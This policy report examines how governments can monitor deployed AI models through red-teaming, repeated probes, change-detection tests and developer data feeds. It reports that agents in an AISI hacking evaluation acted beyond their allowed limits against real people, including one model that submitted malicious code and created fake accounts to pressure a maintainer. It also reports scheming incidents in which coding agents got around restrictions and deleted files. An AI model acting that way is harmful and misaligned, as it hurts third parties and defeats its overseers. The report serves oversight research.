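| CAISSI: OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer | Early access, then the released product | Two | Within one business day |
| AISI: safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | Prototypes, models without some guardrails, internal policies, the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitors | More than a dozen detailed reports | Not given |
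| Both: Anthropic's filters against forbidden requests | Versions from unprotected to fully protected, design documents, live filter scores | "A range", with no number | Not given |

AISI's work with OpenAI began in May 2025 and continued through two product launches, in July and August. The teams met about once a week, and AISI repeatedly attacked prototypes that OpenAI strengthened between attacks. Anthropic described daily contact with the institutes during the most intense periods. Both companies concluded that long collaborations find more than single evaluations do. After one discovery, Anthropic redesigned its safeguards instead of just fixing the individual flaw.

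The testers had advantages that a real attacker would lack. For example, OpenAI had switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts, so AISI could keep trying after attempts that would normally have led to a ban. By the end, AISI could find attacks that worked universally only by using sophisticated methods, and developing them set off many of OpenAI's alarms. OpenAI concluded that its usage monitoring would probably catch anyone else who tried. This prediction about its own monitoring may be right, but AISI did not see actual customers' accounts during the exercise.

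The public knows about this government work largely because the companies described it. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) is a short notice that refers readers to the companies' posts for details, and AISI's post does the same. The companies had an interest in reporting flaws they had already repaired. Repairing two serious problems within a day is a good result, but nobody has published comparable times for the other reports, so this is weak evidence of how fast developers usually act on an institute's findings.

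### What went wrong during AISI's own tests

Government testing can cause incidents. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine hacking evaluation. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had set AI agents a security challenge, with some safety filters off and access to the open internet, to show what an attacker could do with such agents. In 10 of the 122 runs, which covered several models, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

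In the most serious case, Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and told the public a week later. The agents could have begun acting some time before the discovery.

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most of its work at the end of September. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes AISI made with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI tightened agents' internet access, redesigned the evaluations and began to monitor them in real time, a step it took only after an incident of its own.

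Järviniemi and colleagues later recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models behaved similarly. In September AISI had separately reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

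The incident bears on how much access a government should want, because a mistake is more dangerous when the model has no filters. AISI was open about its failure, and Anthropic did its own analysis of the model's behaviour. But most of what the public knows about the incident comes from AISI, which caused it. Governments have the same problem when they rely on developers' accounts of their own models.

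### The White House and the American centre

During 2026 the White House took more control of American testing and made it less public. In April it removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned a few months later. Since then the head of NIST has also been acting director of the centre.

In early June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It called for a framework under which companies could voluntarily give the government access to new models up to 30 days before wider release, to protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. The order covers the period before release, so it does little to help monitor models already in use. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing, according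 to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites Wall Street Journal reporting.

At about the same time, administration officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order. The centre expected to keep testing models and to share results inside government. Findings on two Chinese models were still published during the pause. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) appeared on 17 July, and the Kimi K3 findings came out soon afterwards. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press still described the centre as no longer publishing its research.

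The framework that the order called for also remains unpublished. The White House finalised it in August, but CBS News reported on 10 September that the text had not been released. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government that month. But Cairncross's office refused to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the framework provides for any testing of models after their release. The administration also hasn't said how it will monitor whether companies keep to the voluntary safety pact it reached with them in September.

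On 8 November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute findings that the AI industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The ABC News account describes no case in which anyone changed a result, so the concern about the centre's independence is so far about who can influence it.

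The centre had limited influence before this. In mid-2026 the government used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The centre appears to have tested the model days before it went offline, but Transformer concluded that the evaluations had little effect on the decision, which came from a contest among presidential advisers. AISI has no power to give orders either, but it is better connected. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre. This helps its findings reach people who can act on them, but it also places AISI close to the government of the day.

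### Which instruments the institutes have used

Both institutes use privileged access more than any other tool. Developers have given them access to unreleased models, models without safeguards and, in AISI's case, the reasoning of a company's safety monitors.

Both institutes have also sent test questions to deployed models, but not routinely. When CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, it compared the model with American ones, using cloud APIs to reach OpenAI's and Anthropic's. It measured the American models' abilities on versions with the outer layer of safeguards switched off. For the safeguard and hijacking tests, however, it used Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and others in the same configuration that the public gets, so those tests in effect probed deployed models. CAISI has not reported repeating them to look for changes.

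Neither institute has disclosed receiving a live data feed from a developer or host. Anthropic gave testers its filters' scores in real time, but those scores rated the testers' own attempts to get past the filters and contained nothing about customers. Neither institute has reported placing its staff inside a developer for any length of time. The outside researchers who visited OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack came from private organisations.

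## What can a government learn by sending a model test questions?

Neither AI institute has reported asking a deployed model the same questions day after day, but university researchers have done it. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues sent more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024. The answers drifted gradually and sometimes shifted abruptly. Some shifts matched updates developers had announced, and others had no known explanation. A government could run a similar survey with safety questions.

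### From a question to an alarm

Officials would start by choosing behaviours to track, such as refusing to help with a biological weapon, answering medical questions correctly or accepting an order to stop. Each behaviour needs its own score, because an average can hide a change. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained small open-weight models on bad medical advice and looked for side effects. In a preliminary run, the training made self-interested answers clearly more common, but the overall score for seven behaviours did not change.

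Kaplan tested each of two behaviours with 30 questions in six wordings each. A monitoring office would have to replace questions over time, because a question that leaks into a model's training data may test only the model's memory. If the office replaced them all at once, it couldn't compare new results with old ones, so it would retire a few at a time and run old and new questions together for a while.

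Some questions should have answers that the news can't change. Cen and colleagues asked about the candidates' records before 2024 as well as about the current campaign. If answers about the past changed, the likely cause was the model. The cause is harder to identify when chatbots search the web. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tracked chatbots' political judgements before the November 2026 midterm elections. Over 25 days, the drift in most chatbots' judgements was smaller than the differences between chatbots, and it could have come from model updates, changes in routing or news that the chatbots found online.

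The office then buys access, preferably through accounts that don't identify it, and asks each question several times because a model's answers vary. It also has to test more than one setting, because a model can do well in its default setting and worse in another. Many models can reason step by step before answering, and customers often switch this off to save money. Kaplan retrained one such model on data in which three-quarters of the medical advice was harmful. With reasoning on, which was the default, its answers to questions about self-interest were no worse than those of a model trained only on good advice, but with reasoning off it gave the desired answer 30 percentage points less often.

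A simple rule can grade multiple-choice answers, but another language model usually has to grade open-ended ones. Software compares the scores with a baseline from an earlier period and raises an alarm if the difference is too large to be chance. A person should read the answers, repeat the test questions and ask the developer what changed before anyone treats the alarm as a finding.

### How many probes it takes

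Suppose a model fails on a share *p* of some kind of request. The chance that *n* independent probes all come back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, at 95 percent confidence:

p ≈ 3/n.

After 10,000 probes without a failure, the true failure rate could therefore still be 3 in 10,000. If the model handled a billion such requests a day (an assumed figure), that would allow up to 300,000 failures a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take 3 million clean probes and would still allow up to 1,000 failures a day. These limits hold only if the probes resemble what people really ask.

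Some researchers try to forecast rare failures before they occur. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test question is to produce a harmful answer, and uses the pattern among the riskiest questions to predict the worst cases in a much larger deployment. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies similar statistics to 7,725 harmful questions, using 30 percent of them to forecast the risk from the rest. The forecast worked, but all the questions were paraphrases of the same 309 requests. Forecasting what millions of strangers will type is harder, and the 2025 paper assumes that future requests will resemble past ones.

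Detecting a change takes fewer probes than ruling out a rare failure, provided the behaviour is fairly common. To compare a failure rate p₁ in one period with p₂ in another, an office needs about this many probes in each:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent when nothing has changed (the "5 percent level"), and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change (the test's "power"). The formula gives about 2,300 probes per period for a rise from 1 to 2 percent, and about 235,000 for a rise from 0.01 to 0.02 percent.

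These numbers assume that each probe is independent evidence. Six wordings of one question are not independent, because a model that fails on one will often fail on the others. If the correlation between them were 0.5, the office would need 3.5 times as many probes, or about 8,000 per period instead of 2,300. Kaplan therefore treated each question, rather than each wording, as one piece of evidence. With 30 questions, the method could reliably detect a shift of about 3 percentage points in a model that gave the desired answer 95 percent of the time. For less consistent models, the smallest detectable shift was 6.5 to 11 points. With a set of 35 harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points, so a short list of dangerous questions can reveal only large shifts.

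Mistakes in grading add to the problem. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, have people label a small sample of answers to measure how often an AI grader catches a bad answer (its true positive rate, TPR) and how often it wrongly flags a good one (its false positive rate, FPR). The share of answers it will flag is then

FPR + (TPR − FPR) × the true failure rate.

A grader might catch 90 percent of bad answers and wrongly flag 2 percent of good ones. If 1 percent of answers are bad, it will flag 2.9 percent of all answers, and more than two-thirds of the flagged answers will be good. With this grader, detecting a rise in bad answers from 1 to 2 percent takes about 6,500 probes per period.

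Estimates of how much the grader matters depend on which sources of variation are counted. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that standard errors calculated in the usual way were 53 to 70 percent smaller than they should have been, because they ignored the choice of grading model and the wording of its instructions. Kaplan attributed only 2 to 16 percent of the noise to the grader, but measured this by having the same grader score the same answers twice, which leaves out the variation that Messing counted. If an office keeps its grader and instructions fixed, most of their bias cancels out when it compares one month with the next, but the bias remains in any single failure rate the office announces, such as 1 percent.

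### Too many alarms

An office that tracked 20 behaviours at 10 endpoints would have 200 measures. Testing each one daily at the 5 percent level would produce about ten false alarms a day even if nothing changed, and staff would soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but delays the discovery of small changes. If the office tests 200 measures each day at the 0.025 percent level (5 percent divided by 200), it can expect one false alarm every 20 days. A small, lasting rise in failures may then go unnoticed for months, because no single day's result is unusual enough to trigger an alarm.

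A cumulative-sum test (CUSUM), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up small deviations. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, suggest trying it on AI endpoints. Each day the office calculates *z*, the number of standard deviations by which the day's failure rate exceeds the baseline, and updates a running total:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − 0.5).

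On ordinary days the total stays near zero, because the office subtracts 0.5 each time. If the failure rate rises and stays high, the total climbs until it passes a limit. The table compares the rules for an office that sends 2,300 probes a day for each measure and knows from long experience that the normal failure rate is 1 percent. The figures are approximate, and the cumulative-sum test uses a limit of 6.4.

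| Alarm rule | False alarms across 200 measures | Average wait after a rise to 1.2% | Usual wait after a rise to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily test at the 5% level | 10 a day | 4 days | Same day |
| Daily test at the 0.025% level | 1 every 20 days | About 5 months | Same day |
| Cumulative sum | About 1 every 20 days | About 2 weeks | Second day |

The cumulative sum therefore takes about a day longer than a daily test to detect a large change, but it detects a small one months sooner. An office could run it alongside a strict daily test and accept a few more false alarms.

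Scores from real endpoints vary more than these calculations assume. Kaplan found that an unmodified model's scores differed by up to about 3 points on different servers. An office should therefore first compare a model with itself to learn how much its scores vary when the model hasn't changed.

### Checking whether it is still the same model

An office can also test directly whether an endpoint still serves the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two sets of sampled answers to the same 20 to 25 prompts. One set comes from a reference, such as the published files of an open-weight model or the same endpoint a month earlier, and the other comes from the endpoint today. They measure the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both have the same token, and then calculate

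D = average similarity within the reference set + average similarity within the endpoint's set − 2 × average similarity between the sets.

If both sets come from the same model, D should be close to zero. To see how large D can get by chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate D each time. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent to detect changes such as compressing or watermarking a model. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues ran the test on 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's open-weight Llama models, and 11 of them differed from the files Meta had published.

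This doesn't prove that 11 hosts were cheating. Honest hosts choose different settings, for example for how much randomness they allow, and these also change the answers. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test designed to tolerate such differences. It uses the claimed model to calculate how surprising each token in an answer is, and gives the whole answer a score:

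z = Σ(surprise − expected surprise) / √Σ(variance of surprise).

An unusual setting tends to shift all the scores together, while a substitute model produces individual answers with very high scores. The test adjusts for the common shift and counts the answers that still score above 3.

At 26 honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 percent. The researchers then simulated hosts that secretly sent 10 percent of requests to another model. With 200 requests, the test caught this at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. An adapted version of the 2024 test, recalibrated to allow for the same range of honest settings, never caught it in the two set-ups where the researchers compared the tests. The new test also failed completely in one case, when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform. A government looking for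 unannounced version changes would need the test to work in that case. The test also needs the claimed model's files, which outsiders don't have for closed models such as GPT-6 or Claude.

*KBF* (2026) compares a reseller's endpoint with the developer's official one, so it does not need the model's files. It uses the limits of a model's knowledge as a fingerprint. In a test across 16 endpoints, it detected all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 controls. This method could expose a dishonest reseller, but it could miss a change the developer made to the official endpoint, because the reference would change too.

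Two other methods are cheap enough to run every hour. One, from Chauvin and colleagues (2025), sends the letter "x" and records the probabilities that some APIs report for the most likely first tokens of the reply. In laboratory tests, it could detect a single step of extra training. The researchers monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and raised an alarm only when a reading was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply.

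*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the reply. With randomness at its minimum, a model normally begins its answer to a given input with the same token every time. The researchers search for unusual inputs for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token, because even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie. They found 8 lasting changes at 53 endpoints in 23 days. In one case, the hosting company Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model, as its changelog confirmed.

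| Test | What the tester needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Answers from the endpoint and a reference | Less than $1 per audit |
| *API-TAIL* | The claimed model's files and 200 answers | Less than $0.16 per audit, plus 2 to 8 minutes on a graphics chip |
| Chauvin and colleagues (2025) | Token probabilities, which 23% of the endpoints they reached return | $0.14 per endpoint a year, checked hourly |
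| Chauvin and colleagues (2026) | Text only | $0.52 per endpoint a year, checked hourly |

The hourly methods are best used to decide when to run the longer, more expensive set of questions. They can detect a change, but an official can't tell from the results whether a developer has weakened a safeguard or merely updated its server software.

### What probes see well and what they miss

Test questions are a good way to detect changes in what a model refuses. *RefusalBench* (2026) put the same 141 prompts about biological research to three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, five times each. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 showed no statistically significant difference. Version 4.7 refused 23 prompts that 4.6 had answered, and it answered none that 4.6 had refused. The refusal rate for requests that the researchers classed as benign rose from 32.9 percent to 76.6 percent. The new refusals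 made the model less useful without making it safer, because version 4.6 had already refused all the prompts with potential for misuse. The same method would show if a model began to give dangerous answers it had previously withheld.

Probes can also reveal a loss of accuracy, which developers sometimes miss. Chauvin and colleagues note in a 2026 paper that software faults at Anthropic in 2025 degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone found the cause. At their peak, the faults affected 16 percent of requests to one model. Daily outside probes would have had a fair chance of detecting a fault of that size.

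But an API may not give the answers that the public sees. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, simulated users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Through the API, ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, as in the chat interface, where it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. ChatGPT-5 showed a smaller difference, in the opposite direction. When the researchers retested one API endpoint after two months, its behaviour had reversed. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports a similar gap for Claude Opus 4.1. On the website, the model refused in all 15 runs to rate the reliability of a pseudo-scientific claim about human populations, but through the API it gave the claim the same score every time.

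An office that wants to know what answers the public gets must therefore also test the chat products, which is harder to automate. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, research assistants copied every message by hand. Cen and colleagues left chat products out because of limits on the number of questions and because past chats could influence later answers.

Short questions also don't show how an agent behaves over hours of work with real tools. Kaplan cites an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which extra safety training made a model behave well in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. A government can build agent tests, but each run takes longer and costs more, so it can run fewer of them. An official with an ordinary account also can't see the instructions, tools and training that business customers add.

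Probes also can't reach models used only inside a company, such as the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. They can't show what real users ask for, or whether a developer recognises the government's questions and treats them differently.

### What a probing programme would cost

DailyBench, a project that ran standard tests on five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. A government could afford that. Cen and colleagues' four-month survey cost $33,482, plus $11,300 in free credits from OpenAI and Google. Each request to OpenAI cost about 0.7 cents, including the amount covered by credits.

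At that price, 2,300 daily probes for each of 200 measures would cost about $3,200 a day, or $1.2 million a year. But Cen and colleagues cut off answers at 128 tokens, and current models may produce thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. If each probe cost ten times as much, the probes would cost about $12 million a year, more than the American centre's annual budget of $10 million. Grading, staff and agent tests would add to that. Running the full set weekly would cut the cost of the probes to under $2 million a year, and the hourly tripwires could cover the days in between at almost no cost.

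### Evidence that people and agents leave in public

Governments can also learn about deployed models without querying them, by studying the conversations that users post online. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched screenshots and shared links of AI conversations on the social network X for signs of "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developer or user did not intend. Software screened and scored 183,420 transcripts posted between October 2025 and March 2026, and the team identified 698 separate incidents of scheming or related behaviour. In some, coding agents got around restrictions and deleted important files.

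Probes would probably miss many of these incidents, since they happened during real work. The number of incidents per month rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so growing public interest doesn't fully explain the increase. But nobody knows how many conversations took place in total, and the use of agents may have grown too, so the increase doesn't show that any given model became more likely to misbehave. People can also fake screenshots, and users who don't notice a problem won't post about it.

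Databases of AI incidents are another public source, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that they rely heavily on news stories, which are more likely to cover dramatic harm than technical failures. A report can also take weeks or months to appear in the databases.

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, interviewed 14 experts and listed 12 kinds of trace that an AI system outside human control might leave. They rated users' transcripts highly for both feasibility and value. They rated signs that a system was copying itself to other computers as equally valuable, but thought outsiders had little chance of finding them unless regulators could get data from the companies involved. When the paper appeared in June 2026, nobody had tried these methods on a confirmed case. Independent investigators found messages from OpenAI's agents on public websites only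 after the Hugging Face attack a month later. That fits Bollinger and colleagues' conclusion that public evidence alone cannot detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, because many of the most revealing records, such as logs of requests to a model, stay inside the companies.

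## What could a live data feed from developers show?

A live data feed would give a government some of the company records that it can't get from probes or public traces. The feed could contain anything from a message that a service is running to the full text of every conversation.

### Six kinds of feed

In 2024, Stein and colleagues listed nine kinds of data that governments could start requesting from AI companies. They described the drawbacks of each and, for most, gave a precedent from another field. The table covers most of their list, adds model versions and flagged conversations, and lists the feeds from least to most revealing.

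| Feed | Question it answers | Who already collects something similar |
|---|---|---|
| Service status and model version | Is the service working, and which model is answering? | Britain's Financial Conduct Authority monitors whether payment services are running |
| Usage totals by sector and region | Who relies on AI, and where? | The US Census Bureau surveys businesses about AI use |
| Counts from misuse filters | How much suspected misuse do companies block? | The EU collects online platforms' moderation decisions |
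| Records of agents' tool use | What do AI systems do on their own? | Developers and the operators of the tools |
| Flagged conversations | What did the suspected misuse involve? | A US clearinghouse receives companies' reports of child sexual abuse |
| Full logs | How do people use the model, including in ways no filter looks for? | Developers, and researchers who recruit volunteers |

Version records would be most useful alongside probes. If a model's test scores fell, officials could check whether the developer had changed the model, its system prompt or its filters just before the drop. Downtime records matter less for now, because competition already pushes companies to keep their services running. They would matter more if hospitals or power companies came to depend on a single model.

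Usage totals could show that kind of dependence early, but companies may not want to reveal which markets their competitors have neglected. Sector labels are less reliable than the totals. A host knows which software company sent a request, but that company may serve both hospitals and casinos. Attendees at the American centre's workshops told Rao and colleagues that employees also use AI at work through personal accounts, and a feed would probably count this work as private use.

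Misuse counts are hard to compare between companies, because each filters differently. Ansari found that Amazon sells customers a filter they can adjust, while Anthropic runs its own filter on its servers. OpenAI offers a free filter that customers can call themselves, and Google lets customers set the threshold for four categories of harm. Google's count of blocked answers could therefore fall just because customers loosened their settings. Stein and colleagues warn that a duty to report misuse may also encourage companies to detect less of it, and that the figures could help attackers.

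Records of tool use would show actions such as opening a website, running code or sending a message. Stein and colleagues wanted this data to assess how far AI systems could operate without people, though companies may regard their choice of tools as a trade secret. These records can be incomplete. When Claude controls a computer, the customer normally supplies the machine, so Anthropic sees the command and whatever result the customer's software sends back, but not everything the command did. Anthropic and Google add digital signatures to some of a model's reasoning, and Google also signs its requests to use tools. The signatures let each company's own systems detect later changes, but they don't let outsiders verify the record.

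Flagged conversations would let officials judge for themselves whether a filter was right to flag them. The closest precedent is the CyberTipline, through which technology companies report suspected child sexual abuse to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) audited companies' published data on such abuse and found significant quality problems in the data from three of them. Two of the three had also made claims that conflicted with their data.

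Only full logs would let officials look for problems that nobody had thought to filter for, such as a model that flatters its users or makes them too dependent on it. Researchers built one such collection, WildChat, from a million ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to share, but volunteers may not be typical users. Even a complete log doesn't show why someone asked a question, which Rao and colleagues cite as a limit of Clio, an Anthropic tool that summarises how people use Claude without letting staff see individual conversations.

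### Which records companies already keep

Ansari rated the readiness of twenty mechanisms for governing deployed models and found that fifteen rely on technology that at least one major company already runs. Six of the twenty are for monitoring, and Ansari rated four of those six as ready. Two of the four are the token counts and account records that every request generates. Companies also keep separate counts of the tokens a model uses for reasoning and those it reuses from earlier requests, and they record, with some gaps, which region served a request. The regional records show where a company routed a request, but not the location of the chip that processed it.

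The fifth monitoring mechanism, logging which parts of a model are active, would take two to three years. Many large models contain sub-networks called experts, only a few of which are used for any one request. A log of the active experts could indicate whether customers were mostly writing code or looking up facts, without anyone reading their text. The models already generate this information, but none of the four companies in the study lets customers see it. Ansari rated the sixth mechanism, measuring the energy each request uses, as speculative.

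By these ratings, a government could have a feed of usage totals fairly soon, but proof that the totals are true would take longer. Ansari expects that in two to three years, commercial AI services could run models inside a sealed part of a chip that certifies which software is running. Attaching a certificate to every answer to show which model produced it would take five to ten years.

"Ready" means only that a company uses the underlying technology, not that a regulator could rely on the results. Ansari rated thirteen of the twenty mechanisms adequate against users with few resources, but only three against the most capable users. None was adequate against a host with state-level resources, which could falsify its own records. These ratings are mostly one person's judgements. A second rater checked seven of the readiness ratings, agreed with five and was one step more cautious about the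 other two.

### Could anyone read it all?

Suppose a developer handles a billion conversations a day, each 2,000 tokens long. At about four bytes per token, that is 8 terabytes of text a day, which a government could easily store. Having a cheap AI model read it all, at $0.10 per million tokens, would cost $200,000 a day, or $73 million a year, for this one developer. That is more than seven times the American centre's annual budget and most of AISI's, but a small sum for a national government.

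Acting on the results is harder, because dangerous conversations are rare. Suppose there are a billion conversations a day and one in a million is dangerous, which makes 1,000 a day. A filter that catches 90 percent of them will flag 900. If it also flags 0.1 percent of innocent conversations, it will raise about a million false alarms, so only about one alert in 1,100 will be real. Most alerts are false because the base rate, the share of conversations that are dangerous, is so low. Checking every alert for five minutes would take about 10,000 analysts working eight hours a day.

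A second filter could reread only the flagged conversations. Because there are so few, the government could use a model that costs a hundred times as much per token and still spend only $20,000 a day. If the second filter had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would leave 810 dangerous conversations and about 1,000 innocent ones, which nineteen analysts could check.

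But the two filters' mistakes probably won't be independent. The innocent conversations that the first filter wrongly flags, such as a novelist working out a poisoning plot or a student practising computer security, would also be hard for a second filter to classify correctly. Shared mistakes are even more likely if the filters were trained on similar examples or use the same underlying model.

The effect of shared mistakes can be calculated. If each filter flags a share *p* of innocent conversations, and the correlation between their false alarms is *r*, the share that both flag is

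p² + r × p(1 − p).

With *p* at 0.1 percent, the first term is one in a million, and even a small correlation makes the second term much larger. The table uses the same correlation for the dangerous conversations that the filters catch.

| Filters | Dangerous conversations flagged | Innocent conversations flagged | Analysts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 900 | 1,000,000 | 10,400 |
| Two, independent | 810 | 1,000 | 19 |
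| Two, correlation of 0.1 | 819 | 101,000 | 1,060 |
| Two, correlation of 0.5 | 855 | 500,000 | 5,200 |

Two filters with a correlation of 0.1 produce about a hundred times as many false alarms as independent filters would. The second filter also can't catch the 100 dangerous conversations that the first one missed, some of which may come from people who have learned to disguise their requests.

A second check would be more independent if it used different evidence, such as whether many new accounts had sent similar requests or whether the same account had triggered other alarms. The feed would then have to link conversations to accounts, which would make it more intrusive. The government could also receive only the conversations that the developer's filters flag. This would eliminate most of the reading, but it would let the developer decide what officials see.

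All these results assume a rate of one in a million, but nobody knows the real rate. If it were one in 100 million, a single filter would flag nine dangerous conversations along with the same million false alarms. Filters work much better for common problems. If one conversation in a hundred involved fraud, the same filter would flag nine million real cases, and 90 percent of its alerts would be correct. A government could therefore use a feed to measure common misuse accurately, long before it could reliably find a rare plot to build a weapon.

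### What practitioners told the American centre

Rao and colleagues give the most detailed official account of why monitoring is difficult. In April and May 2025 the centre held two small workshops, with 33 federal experts and 26 from outside government, and a larger one with 157 people, including academics, cloud providers, independent testers and businesses that use AI. It also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the workshop comments and passages from the papers into six categories of monitoring, then divided each category into neglected areas, known obstacles and open questions. The table pairs each category with a problem that would affect a government feed.

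| Category | What it asks | A problem for a feed |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Correct answers to compare with the model's are often late, costly or unavailable |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Logs are scattered across many computer systems |
| Human factors | Is the system clear to people, and is its work good? | Companies make too little use of the telemetry they have |
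| Security | Is the system safe from attack and misuse? | A model may behave deceptively when someone is watching |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and rules? | Many organisations don't track violations of their own terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system help people flourish? | Harm spread across thousands of people may not be visible in any one case |

Other problems affect all six categories. Practitioners had no trusted standards for what to measure or how, and each database of AI incidents used its own criteria. Monitoring costs money and needs experts who are hard to hire. Even a company willing to share its logs may be unable to, because it has promised its business customers confidentiality and because the logs can contain personal data that it can't legally share without consent.

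Workshop attendees talked more about how people interact with AI, while a larger share of the papers dealt with security. Rao and colleagues suggest that human interaction with AI may therefore be relatively unexplored. A government feed with fields designed only to catch attackers would record little about users who come to harm by relying on a model.

The report collects opinions and does not measure how common or serious each problem is. Its literature review stopped in June 2025, and it covers monitoring by anyone, including companies that watch their own systems. Before asking for a feed, a government would have to settle several of the report's open questions, such as who must act on a finding and whether riskier uses need closer monitoring. The lack of common standards is the most practical of these problems to solve, since a regulator can prescribe a format, as the European Union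 has done for a different industry.

### The European Union's feed from online platforms

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform that removes a post, delists a product or suspends an account must tell the user why and, "without undue delay", send a record of the decision to a public database. The database opened in September 2023. In September 2026 the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed that 367 platforms had submitted 3.8 billion records in the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day. Software made 43 percent of the decisions without human involvement.

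According to the European Commission's *API and Schema*, a platform's software sends up to 100 records at a time, and the database returns each one with a unique number and a timestamp. If no confirmation arrives, the platform has to send the record again. New platforms first practise on a test version. Platforms with few records can use a web form instead of software. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) counts 35 fields in the format. They cover the type of content, the restriction, the rule the content broke, the relevant dates, and whether software found the content or made the decision. Platforms choose many answers from fixed lists and must leave out personal data.

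The volume of records is manageable because each one is short and contains no posts or videos. *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, an independent website that repackages the data, puts the raw archive at about 4 terabytes, half of what the imaginary AI developer would produce in a day. The website also shows that a few marketplaces dominate the totals. Google Shopping alone delists hundreds of millions of products a month, so a rise in the overall count may have nothing to do with hate speech or fraud.

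The records are much worse than the technology. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares 630 million records that eight social media platforms submitted in the second half of 2025 with the totals in the platforms' own transparency reports. The two should match. The last two columns of the table count actions that platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their terms.

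| Platform | Days without records | Typical delay | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 0 | Almost none | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| Pinterest | 16 | Almost none | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 36 | 17.6 days | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| X | 52 | 30.9 days | None shown | 20.9 million |

LinkedIn was the most punctual of the four, but its database entries covered less than 4 percent of the actions in its report, so a punctual feed isn't necessarily complete. Snapchat had the opposite mismatch for content that users had reported as illegal, with about 1.8 million actions in the database and 2,961 in its report. The mismatches don't show which figure is right, and some may come from the way platforms classify their decisions.

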